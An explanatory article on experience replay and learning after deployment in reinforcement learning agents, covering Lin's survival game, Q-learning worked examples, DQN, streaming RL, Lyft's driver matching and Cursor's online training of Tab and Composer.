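# Online learning from a replay memory of deployed experience in reinforcement learning agents

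## How an agent learns values from stored experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Developers can finish this training before release and deploy a frozen agent, whose parameters no longer change, or they can let the agent keep learning in use. One way to keep it learning is to store its experience in a replay memory (or replay buffer), repeatedly sample from it, and use each sample to correct the agent's estimates of how good its actions are.

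Learning from stored experience is called experience replay. The method dates from the early 1990s, and the research that established it used it to train agents in simulated worlds.

### A small agent and its values

In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) tested experience replay on a simple agent that moves around a board of 25 by 25 cells with fifteen pieces of food, some obstacles and four enemies. The agent can step to any of the four neighbouring cells and sees only the area around it. It starts with 40 units of energy, uses one per step and gains 15 from each piece of food. The enemies move at 80% of the agent's speed, partly at random but tending to approach it. A game ends when the food is gone, an enemy catches the agent or the agent runs out of energy.

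The reward is 0.4 for eating a piece of food, −1 for dying and 0 for everything else. Lin chose 0.4 after trying a few values. He wanted the agent to get as much food as possible, and noted that maximising the reward would not necessarily achieve exactly that, although with these values the two goals were unlikely to differ much.

Most steps earn nothing, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to action. A step towards food and a step into a dead end both score 0. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

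r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Lin set it to 0.9. Food that the agent reaches on its third step adds 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324 to the return, and death on the third step subtracts 0.81.

A value estimate is the agent's estimate of this total. V(s) is the estimate for being in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the estimate for taking action a in situation s. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. An agent with Q-values can simply take the available action with the highest estimate, so any change to its estimates can change what it does. Lin's agent mostly did this while learning, but it sometimes picked an action with a lower estimate, because it could only find out whether that estimate was wrong by trying the action.

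### The Q-learning update

The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and has to improve them from experience. Its raw material is the transition, a record of one step: the situation, the action, the reward, the next situation, and whether the episode (here, one game) ended. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, turns each transition into one small correction:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

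- Q(s,a) is the present estimate for the action that the agent took.
- r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the situation in which the agent found itself next.
- max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. If the episode ended, this term is 0.
- r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the target, a second opinion on Q(s,a) that takes account of what has just happened.
- The whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the present estimate.
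- α is the learning rate, the fraction of that gap which the update closes.

The target is partly a guess, since it contains the estimate for s′. Updating one estimate towards a target built from another is called bootstrapping. It works because true values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the true value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted true value of the best action afterwards. Watkins showed that Q-learning finds the best policy when the agent keeps its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each situation and action, provided that it tries every entry infinitely often and a few weak conditions hold. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, and the estimates can become unstable.

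### Two transitions, used three times

Suppose a world has two situations, A and B, and a goal. Each situation has only one action, so the action values can be written as Q(A) and Q(B). The agent moves from A to B and receives no reward, then moves from B to the goal and receives a reward of 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let both estimates start at 0.

The agent walks through once and updates its estimates after each step. When it moves from A to B, the reward is 0 and Q(B) is still 0, so the target is 0 and Q(A) stays at 0. When it moves from B to the goal, the target is 1, and Q(B) moves halfway there, to 0.5. If the agent discards each transition after one use, it must return to A and repeat the step to B before Q(A) can change.

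If the agent has stored both transitions, it can apply the same update rule to them again in the same order. The target for A is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Q(A) rises to 0.225, and Q(B) rises to 0.75. Another replay raises both values again.

| Pass | Target for A | Q(A) | Target for B | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First replay | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second replay | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.875 |

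The agent has learned about A without acting again. With more replays, Q(A) approaches 0.9 and Q(B) approaches 1, the correct values in this world.

The order of replay also matters. If the agent replays the step into the goal before the step out of A, Q(A) reaches 0.3375 after the first replay and 0.5625 after the second, because the agent corrects B before using it to update A. Lin replayed his games backwards for this reason. In a corridor of twenty steps with a reward only at the end, updates made in walking order carry the reward back by one situation per walk, so the estimate for the starting point stays at 0 until the twentieth walk. A single backward replay after the first walk carries the reward all the way back to the starting point.

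However, replay adds no new information. The two stored transitions don't show what a different action at A would have done. Lin described the collection of past experiences as a model of the world that contains the actions, their results and, implicitly, how often each result occurs. The model's accuracy depends on how well those experiences reflect the real frequencies. Lin gives the example of an action that brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and no penalty 20% of the time. If the agent has just avoided the penalty by luck and replays that one experience repeatedly, its estimate of the penalty drifts towards zero.

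### Why replay helps

The plainest reason to replay experience is that an agent can learn more from each transition. Lin argued that using a transition for one update and then discarding it is wasteful, because some experiences are rare and obtaining others has drawbacks, such as damage. In his survival game, replay made learning significantly faster for both of the learning methods he tried. It had less effect on final performance. After 300 training games, agents with and without replay performed about equally well in one of his two studies, and the gap seemed to be closing in the other. On this evidence, the main benefit of replay was faster learning, which matters a good deal when each trial can do harm.

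Replay also breaks up the correlation between consecutive samples, which matters when a neural network holds the value estimates. All situations share the network's parameters, so an update for one situation shifts the estimates for many others. Consecutive moments are much alike, so training on them in order pushes the parameters repeatedly in one direction. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this can create a feedback loop. If the action with the highest estimated value is to move left, nearly all the incoming data come from the left-hand side of the screen. When the estimates shift to favour moving right, the data come mostly from the right. Because the parameters affect which data arrive and the data then change the parameters, learning can oscillate, settle on a bad policy or diverge. Random draws from a large store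 weaken both effects, since each batch mixes moments from many games and many past versions of the policy.

Replay also lets an agent rehearse what it learned earlier. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), added this benefit to the case for replay he had made a year earlier. If an agent spends a long time in one of two parts of its world, each update there also disturbs the network's estimates for the other part, and the agent has to relearn that part when it returns. Lin called this the re-learning problem. Replaying old transitions from the neglected part maintains its estimates, provided that the memory still holds some of those transitions.

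### Learning from actions the agent would no longer take

The agent's policy has usually changed by the time it samples a stored transition. Whether the transition is still usable depends on the learning method.

An on-policy method estimates the value of the current policy and learns only from that policy's own actions. TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that reached superhuman strength, learned this way by playing against itself. An off-policy method can also learn from actions chosen by an older policy, a deliberately random one, or a person. Q-learning is off-policy because of how its update uses each transition. The transition records what happened when the agent took action a in situation s, and that record stays accurate when the policy changes. For everything after the next situation, s′, the update uses the action that current estimates rate best, rather than what the agent did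 at the time. Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning for this reason, since replay always involves data from earlier parameters.

Replaying old actions can distort the value estimates of an on-policy method. Lin tested one such method, the adaptive heuristic critic, alongside Q-learning. It estimates V(s) for the current policy and adjusts a separate policy network to match. If the agent used to take a bad action in some situation and now takes a good one, V(s) should reflect the good action, but each replay of the bad one lowers it. Lin therefore skipped any stored action that the current policy would choose with a probability below some threshold. The critic worked best with a threshold of 0.2, which discards a lot of data. Q-learning did about equally well at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

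Without a threshold, though, Q-learning also did badly. The theory for tabular Q-learning gives no reason to expect this. Lin blamed the network's shared parameters, through which many bad actions in a row can lower the estimates for good actions nearby. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues later replayed everything in its memory without such a filter and still learned well. This may be because it drew single transitions at random, while Lin replayed whole games in sequence, but the two systems differ in so many other ways that it is hard to be sure.

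Off-policy learning also lets an agent learn from a person's experience. Lin played two games himself, stored them as lessons and had some of his agents replay them along with their own experience. This made almost no difference in the easier version of the survival task, but it sped up learning in the harder version. The effect was more striking for a robot that had to dock with a battery charger, which meant driving into it. Without demonstrations, the robot learned early on to avoid obstacles, including the charger, and never learned to dock. With one demonstration it could learn the task, and with four it learned quickly. The robot used the demonstrations as further transitions from which to estimate values rather than copying them, so in principle it could outperform its teacher.

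### From the survival game to Atari

*Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991), a conference paper, tested experience replay among other methods. Lin's 1992 article gave the full account and is usually cited for introducing the technique. The best agent in that article combined Q-learning, replay and lessons from a teacher. On 8,000 new boards, it collected an average of 12.1 of the 15 pieces of food and cleared the board in 39.9% of games. Enemies caught it in 31.9% of games.

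Two decades later, DeepMind made replay a standard part of reinforcement learning with neural networks. Its agent, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), learned to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. DQN used a neural network instead of a table, so each update adjusted the network's parameters slightly to reduce the squared temporal-difference error. The replay memory held the most recent one million frames, and each update used 32 transitions drawn from it at random. The replay ratio is the number of updates per new transition, which is one in the published algorithm. Once the memory is full, each transition is therefore used in about 32 updates on average before newer ones overwrite it.

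The 2013 version beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. It scored 168 on Breakout against the expert's 31. It fell far short of the expert on games that require longer plans, such as Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 against 28,010. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that, in a larger study that year, the agent outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games, and that its performance deteriorated severely when the team disabled replay. This result is stronger than Lin's and fits the correlated-data explanation, since correlated data should do more damage in a large network that learns from raw images than in Lin's small networks with hand-designed inputs.

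Lin's agents and DeepMind's agent both used replay for training before release. Lin's agents learned from 300 training boards, and after every 20 he tested them on 50 others with learning switched off. DeepMind's agent sampled from its memory during a learning phase in an emulator. When Lin's agent died, he put it on a new board with its networks intact, so the mistake wasted only computer time.

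### The loop after release

Deployed experience consists of the transitions an agent records while doing its real job. Suppose a company wants its warehouse robot to get better at docking with its charger as it works. The robot's learning loop has five steps.

1. **Act.** The robot runs on a checkpoint, a saved version of its parameters. It approaches the charger at an angle, misses and has to back off.
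2. **Record.** The robot writes each step of the attempt to the replay memory as a transition, including the reward it received.
3. **Sample.** A learning program draws a batch from the memory. The batch may contain this morning's miss, a success from last month and a docking that an employee steered by hand.
4. **Update.** The program computes the temporal-difference errors and changes the parameters. The estimate for approaching at that angle falls.
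5. **Release.** The new parameters replace the old ones on the robot, which now acts differently and so records different experience.

The Atari algorithm has no separate release step, because every update changes the network that picks the next action. A company can run its robot the same way, or it can train a copy and release a new checkpoint once a week, after tests. The weekly schedule gives people a point at which to intervene, but it increases staleness, which is how far stored experience lags behind the current policy or the current world.

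Off-policy learning can handle much of the mismatch between stored experience and the current policy, but it doesn't correct for changes in the environment. Lin specified from the start that experience replay requires the laws governing the environment not to change, or at least not rapidly, because old experience may otherwise become irrelevant or even harmful. A simulated board meets this condition by design. A warehouse fails to meet it when someone moves the charger, because the memory then holds thousands of records that were accurate when stored but describe the old layout.

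Many systems that learn after deployment use only part of this loop. Some update once on each new piece of data and keep no replay memory, while others adjust the policy directly without learning values. Their results are relevant to learning after deployment in general, but they are weaker evidence about replay.

Saved notes can change an agent's behaviour without the parameter updates that the loop makes. An assistant built on a language model may save a note that a user prefers metric units and read it at the start of the next conversation. In the terms used above, the policy is unchanged, but the situation it receives now includes the note. Notes can alter behaviour a great deal. But given exactly the same input as last month, notes included, an agent with frozen parameters chooses among its actions with the same probabilities as it did then, while an agent that has since updated its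 parameters may not.

The two also differ in how they can be undone. Once someone deletes a note, the model stops reading it. Deleting a transition from a replay memory prevents further sampling, but the updates it has already caused remain in the parameters. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) makes a related distinction within training. A buffer kept beside the weights is explicit state, which engineers can inspect, log and reset. The effect of the order in which past updates arrived is stored in the weights, with no separate file. To remove the effect of a bad batch of deployed experience, the company would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the robot learned from it, and would lose whatever else the robot had learned since.

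## Deciding whether a deployed agent should keep learning

The simplest way for the warehouse company to avoid a bad update is to freeze the robot's policy at release. The robot will then dock as well in its third year as on its first day, if neither it nor the warehouse changes. But wheels wear down and people move chargers, so the company has to weigh the harm from bad updates against the harm from an outdated policy.

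### Four ways to run an agent after release

A frozen agent keeps the same parameters until someone replaces it. Under periodic retraining, the company gathers experience for a while, trains a new checkpoint separately and then releases it. In streaming learning, the agent learns from each event once, as it happens, and then discards it. An agent can also store events in a replay memory and keep learning from them while it works.

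| Option | Adaptation speed | Data needs | Compute after release | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | None | None | Only enough to choose actions | Easiest: testers examine the same parameters that people use |
| Periodic retraining | Hours to weeks, depending on the schedule | A stock of recent experience | Large bursts, usually on separate machines | Good: testers can examine each checkpoint before release |
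| Streaming learning | Immediate, though each event teaches little | A large flow of new events | One small update per event | Hard: the parameters keep changing, and no record of the events remains |
| Replay memory | Fast, but old experience can hold it back | Fewer new events, plus storage | Repeated updates on batches | Hard when updates take effect at once, though investigators can inspect the stored events |

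Developers can combine these options. The weekly release schedule for the warehouse robot, for example, combines a replay memory with periodic retraining. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, describes a similar mix of online learning during each deployment and learning from the collected data between deployments. How often to reuse an experience and when to deploy new parameters on the robot are therefore separate decisions.

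### The argument for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. An agent can stop when its task has been solved, as checkers has, because a program that already plays perfectly has nothing to gain from another game. Most real tasks are too large for this. The agent's network may be unable to represent the best policy, or finding that policy may take more experience than any training phase can supply. In what they call measurable deployment, the agent still receives a reward after release, which shows how well it is doing in the situations it meets. An agent that ignores this information gives up performance it could have had.

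They also identify four sources of change after release:

- The agent's own actions change its world. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can shift its users' tastes.
- The world changes for other reasons, such as seasons, market shifts and ageing hardware.
- People change the goal, and with it the reward, when regulations or business priorities change.
- The agent meets situations that never arose in training, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible.

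The first two best justify learning after deployment, because the changes are frequent and the reward reflects them. The other two are less convincing. When the goal changes, a person has to rewrite the reward anyway and could start a retraining run at the same time. Learning from a rare disaster cannot prevent the first one.

To illustrate the argument, Behdin and colleagues built a simulated pendulum that rusts. The agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there by choosing among seven levels of torque. The reward is always negative and comes closer to zero as the rod becomes more upright and still. Friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of elapsed time, so a push that was once strong enough eventually fails to raise the rod.

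One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. It used Sarsa(λ), an on-policy method that learns action values from each step as it happens and keeps no replay memory. For comparison, checkpoints of this agent, saved every 30,000 steps, ran without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later checkpoints did as well as the agent that kept learning. On a rusting pendulum, they got worse as friction grew, while the learning agent stayed near the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs.

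The experiment shows clearly that a frozen policy can fail when its environment drifts. It is weaker evidence against periodic retraining, because the learning agent's advantage over that approach depends on how quickly the hinge rusts. If friction had barely changed in 30,000 steps, each checkpoint's performance would have dropped little before the next was ready. The learning agent's mistakes also did no damage, because the rod was simulated.

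### Retraining, missing rewards and safety

Companies already retrain their systems, and Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a way to keep learning. They object that people decide when it happens, which ties the agent's progress to what people know. An agent that triggered its own updates might time them better. This matters much more for a probe exploring another planet than for a robot whose engineers work in the same building. Retraining can also be quick. For example, Cursor, a code editor, releases a new version of its suggestion model every 1.5 to 2 hours.

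The authors' advice is more cautious than their main claim. They recommend checking whether the system receives a continuing reward signal, whether its performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. When all three are true, and only then, they say that a company loses performance by keeping its policy fixed. A warehouse that keeps up with changes by retraining weekly would not meet all three conditions.

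Rewards may also be missing or wrong after release. Many instruments can score a robot vacuum cleaner in the factory, but in a home it gets only occasional feedback, and a worn sensor can corrupt what it learns. Behdin and colleagues concede this and limit their claim to rewards that exist and can be trusted, which excludes many cases. Their examples of reliable feedback include click rates, revenue and accepted suggestions, all of which a company can count accurately. But a click does not show that the user was glad to have clicked, and an agent that never stops learning will keep getting better at producing clicks.

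The safety argument against continued learning is that testers can thoroughly examine a fixed policy before release. Supporters of continued learning reply that a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They cite research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety, and add that a learning agent could adapt to new regulations.

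This reply is thin. It correctly shows that a frozen agent can become unsafe, but it doesn't compare that risk with the risk from an agent whose behaviour changes after its tests. Research on safe learning shows that people are working on the problem, but is little evidence that they have solved it. An agent that keeps learning also won't follow a new law unless someone puts the law into its reward or its constraints. The reply treats human intervention only as a source of risk, although it is often how people catch mistakes. Elsewhere, the paper sensibly advises companies to keep fallback policies ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, which requires having a policy whose behaviour people already know.

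### Lyft's driver matching

The ride-hailing company Lyft provides much better evidence that live learning can work. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft rebuilt the system that assigns drivers to riders. The project began in 2020, when the pandemic had upset the supply and demand patterns the old system relied on. The new system learns value estimates from live events and has no replay memory.

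Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting riders and available drivers, gives each possible match a weight and chooses the set of matches with the highest total weight. A trip also moves the driver to a new place, so the closest driver is not always the best choice. Lyft therefore estimates V(s), which is how much an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and earn $300 and $150, the average for that place and time is $225.

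After each match, the system updates its estimate for the driver's starting situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the fare, s′ is the situation at the destination and d is the length of the trip, so a longer trip discounts later earnings more heavily. The term in brackets is again the temporal-difference error. A four-second wait without a match counts as a short trip with no fare, which slightly lowers the estimate for that place. The system weights possible matches by nearly the same quantity, adjusted for the chance that someone cancels.

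Suppose a driver's starting situation is worth $100. One trip pays $20 and ends in an area worth $90, while another pays $15 and ends at an airport that is short of drivers, where the value is $110. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the first trip gains the driver 20 + 90 − 100 = $10 and the second gains 15 + 110 − 100 = $25, so the system weights the airport trip more heavily despite its lower fare. If the driver takes it and α is 0.1, the estimate for the starting situation rises from $100 to $102.50.

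Azagirre and colleagues considered using a deep network for these estimates. Such a network could capture fine differences between places and times, but they judged it not transparent enough to run in real time in such a critical part of the business. Instead, each value is a weighted sum of entries for features such as map squares, times of day and vehicle types:

V(s) ≈ Σ wₛ(k)v(k)

The weights wₛ(k) are fixed in advance, and learning changes only the entries v(k). If downtown San Francisco suddenly has a strange value, an engineer can look up the entries that produced it. In a deep network, the estimate would depend on thousands of shared parameters, and an update from one trip could shift values across the whole city. Being able to trace strange values and limit the reach of each update matters more in live learning than in periodic retraining, because nobody reviews an update before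 it affects the next match.

Lyft tested the new algorithm by switching it on and off for all riders at once. It couldn't use the algorithm for only half of them, because both halves would share the same drivers, and better positioning for one group would affect the other. The team divided the week into blocks of time, randomly chose one block of each neighbouring pair for the new algorithm, and reversed every assignment the following week. Each region had its own random schedule. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, because drivers could only move to where riders wanted to go. The blocks therefore had to be longer than four hours, and the team discarded the data around each switch.

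The experiment ran in all of Lyft's regions in 2021. With the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it introduced the algorithm everywhere later in 2021.

These are large gains for a system that Lyft had already spent years refining. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning live. In the control hours, Lyft matched riders without the new driver values, so the comparison combines the benefit of looking ahead with the benefit of constant updates. Earlier ride-hailing systems learned similar values from historical data and then left them unchanged for a week or so, but Lyft did not report a test against that arrangement. There is some evidence from Miami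 that the updates mattered. Driver values there rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to normal a few days later, a change that values learned the week before would not have reflected.

### Learning without a memory

Lyft's simple sums avoid a long-standing problem in streaming learning with neural networks. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested standard algorithms on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, with the replay memory cut to a single transition. Typical performance was close to random, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each task. Small and moderate memories also gave poor results. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in three widely used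 methods and introduces an alternative that learned on real robots from one transition at a time.

A batch averages the changes that many transitions call for, so one odd transition has little effect. Without a batch, a single surprising event can throw the network off. Elsayed and colleagues deal with this by rescaling observations, rewards and the signals inside the network, and by limiting how far each parameter can move:

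v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + αu / (v + ε)

Here w is a parameter, u is the change computed from the latest event, and v is a decaying record of the size of the largest recent change, with the decay rate set by β. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Because v is never smaller than |u|, each update moves the parameter by less than α.

Their value-learning agents also use an eligibility trace, a fading record of which parameters contributed to recent estimates. The trace provides some of the benefit of replay. In the twenty-step corridor, an agent with a trace can correct its estimate for the starting point as soon as it first reaches the reward, although the correction is weaker for earlier steps. The trace stores a running total instead of individual events, so its memory use doesn't grow as experience accumulates.

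With these changes, streaming agents often matched methods that use batches. They also need very little hardware. One agent learned Pong from the screen image on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, and its win rate rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps. A replay memory of a million such images would need about a gigabyte. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues narrowed the gap further in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by choosing each step size to remove a set fraction of the temporal-difference error. One update of soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method with a replay memory, took more than 100 times as much computation as one of their updates.

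Elsayed and colleagues made the most direct comparison under changing conditions, using a simulated four-legged robot. The floor alternated between high grip and very low grip every two million steps, ten times in all. The streaming agent recovered after every change, and each time a floor type returned, the agent did at least as well as it had the previous time. SAC, with a replay memory of one million transitions, learned well on the first floor, but its performance collapsed at the first change and never properly recovered.

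Old transitions in SAC's memory probably contributed to the initial collapse, but SAC still performed badly after new experience would have refilled the memory, halfway through each two-million-step period. Smaller memories helped in some periods but did not restore lasting adaptation. The network may have lost some of its ability to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity, though the researchers did not establish this. The result is a warning about one replay method in one changing environment, and it leaves open whether replay would do better with the same stabilising techniques.

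Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to those after release in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target, made an abrupt change, and let it continue learning from one event at a time. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. For the streaming agents, it shows the peak and the average over the whole period after each change, using the best variant for that change.

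| Change | Frozen agent | Batch learning, peak | Streaming, peak | Streaming, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg stuck | 6% | 49% | 97% | 75% |
| Target area moved | 0% | 9% | 85% | 44% |
| Slippery floor | 0% | 4% | 68% | 28% |

The batch method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gathers a batch of new experience, learns from it and then discards it. The table shows that learning after release can rescue a failing policy, but it doesn't compare streaming with a replay memory, because PPO doesn't keep one.

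The averages are also well below the peaks, partly because recovery takes time and partly because performance is unstable. On a task where a robot arm pushes a cube, the best agent reached 78% after the target moved, then fell to around 20% as it kept learning. The settings that had worked for walking also made the arm's policy break down before anything had changed, when a frozen agent would have kept working. The researchers fixed this by retuning the settings.

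### When a replay memory is worth its cost

Streaming learning saves memory and computation by using each event only once, so it needs many events. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, call it severely sample-inefficient. They made better use of each event by also training the network to predict its own representation of the next few moments. On 26 Atari games, this raised one streaming agent's score from 0.03 to 0.80 and another's from 0.44 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The agents still needed 100 million frames, or about 19 days of continuous play. That much experience is easy to generate in an emulator, but a warehouse robot that docks a few dozen times a day would take years to gather a useful amount of docking experience.

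Replay is most useful when experience is scarce or expensive to collect. Lyft has much less to gain from it because it makes hundreds of millions of rider-driver matches a year, and last month's matches may not reflect the current market.

Old experience also remains useful for only a limited time. *CLaaS* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn during use from a replay memory. They adjust their policies directly and learn no action values, so the paper offers only indirect evidence about value-learning agents. In one set of tests, performance improved as the system kept each experience for longer, up to 25 updates after collection, and became unstable beyond that. An off-policy value learner can often use older data, but the data still have to describe situations that will recur. For example, records from last December may help a warehouse prepare for this December's rush, but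 records of a charger's old location will mostly get in the way if the charger has moved permanently.

Reusing experience also makes accurate rewards more important. If a faulty sensor records a failed docking as a success, an agent with a replay memory may learn from that error many times before newer events overwrite it, whereas a streaming agent learns from it once.

Finally, the company must be able to tolerate the mistakes an agent makes between a bad update and its discovery. An early version of Lyft's algorithm recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases, but a poor match usually means a longer wait or a less profitable trip. If a robot works close to people, a similar error could injure someone. In that case, the company can still keep a replay memory, but it should train a copy of the network and test the copy before release, even though the robot will adapt more slowly.

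## Recording experience and its rewards

If the company keeps a replay memory, it has to decide what each record will contain before the robot starts work, because it can't recover most of the details afterwards. The basic transition was enough for Lin's survival game, where one agent acted, the rules stayed fixed and every reward arrived immediately. In a warehouse, a record may come from an older checkpoint or from an employee steering by hand, and the reward may arrive the next day or not at all.

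### What each record must hold

Suppose the robot approaches its charger at a bad angle, and an employee takes over just before it would hit a shelf. The record needs several fields besides the transition.

| Field | In this record | What the company cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint that acted | Version 31 | Trace a bad habit to one version, or find everything that version recorded |
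| Probability of the chosen action | 0.2 | Estimate from old records how a different policy would have done |
| Time of the action | 3 March, 9:14 | Separate experience from before and after someone moved the charger |
| Source | Robot 7, own policy | Tell the robot's choices from demonstrations, simulations and other robots' experience |
| Intervention flag | Employee took over at step 4 | Know why the robot did not hit the shelf |
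| How the reward was assigned | Docking sensor, rule 5 | Correct old rewards after finding a fault in the sensor or the rule |
| When the reward was assigned | 3 March, 9:15 | Tell a final reward from a provisional one |

The intervention flag matters most in this example. Without it, the memory holds a reckless approach that ended safely, and replaying that record can raise the estimated value of approaching that way. The company should also keep the raw evidence behind each reward, such as the sensor reading. If it later changes what it wants from the robot, it can recompute old rewards instead of throwing the records away.

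The probability the agent gave to each recorded action lets a learner reweight old records to suit a newer policy, a technique known as importance weighting. The agent has to log this probability when it acts, because recomputing it later from the saved checkpoint can give a different value. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding agent Composer, describes this problem in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The same version of the model, given the same text, can produce slightly or sometimes very different probabilities.

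The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if a program starts from the left and 0.6 if it starts from the right. Composer's model also sends each piece of text through only 8 of 384 sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which 8 it uses. Engineers can fix this part of the problem by recording which sub-networks the model used when it acted.

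### Where the reward comes from

Once an agent is deployed, its reward can come from the outcome of the task, the behaviour of users, a label from an operator, or a learned judge, which is a second model that scores the agent. Outcomes are the most direct source. For example, a sensor can detect whether a robot is drawing current from its charger. Operators can catch problems that sensors miss, such as a docked robot blocking an aisle, but their time is expensive, so they will label few records.

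User behaviour is plentiful and harder to interpret. Cursor's Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, and the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It adjusts its policy directly, with no replay memory. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

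0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, for the same number of requests, and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

A recorded rejection doesn't always mean that the developer disliked the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Tab's method, in which the editor reports a rejection if the developer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who has stepped away is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. If the editor also records which event triggered the rejection, the company can later give timeouts less weight.

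The RLinf team did not have enough real users to test this at scale, so it had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 score each suggestion from 0 to 10. Training on 3,000 Python examples raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on 1,000 other examples from 4.532 to 6.897, higher than that of a model from the same series about twenty times its size. But DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both the training reward and the test score, so some of the gain may reflect how that model scores, and developers might not accept more of the suggestions.

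Delay affects all four sources. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works in the background for half a day may get no response until evening. For this reason, Cassano expects that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the update cycle it worked hard to shorten. If a company waits for late rewards, it trains on older records, but if it closes its records early, it may count a failure as a success because the complaint has not yet arrived.

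Rewards can also be sparse, with a single score covering hundreds of steps. An agent that learns value estimates can use them to pass a late reward back to earlier steps, as in the twenty-step corridor. Composer learns no such estimates, and one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely changes its final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a remedy used in pre-release training. The training program returns to the step with the mistake, inserts a hint that lists the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint. This requires a record that includes the faulty step and its error message.

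Missing feedback needs its own value in the record, separate from a reward of 0. A developer who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up, so recording a 0 would treat an unknown reward as known. Feedback is also unlikely to be missing at random, since people who abandon an agent in frustration stop rating it.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a developer's request. It now belongs to SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build.

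*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trained its Composer agent on users' responses. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from user sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards, and a training program adjusts all the model's weights. The team then tests the new checkpoint, including on tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

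Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They are still worth having in a product people use all day, and they were measured with real developers rather than on a benchmark.

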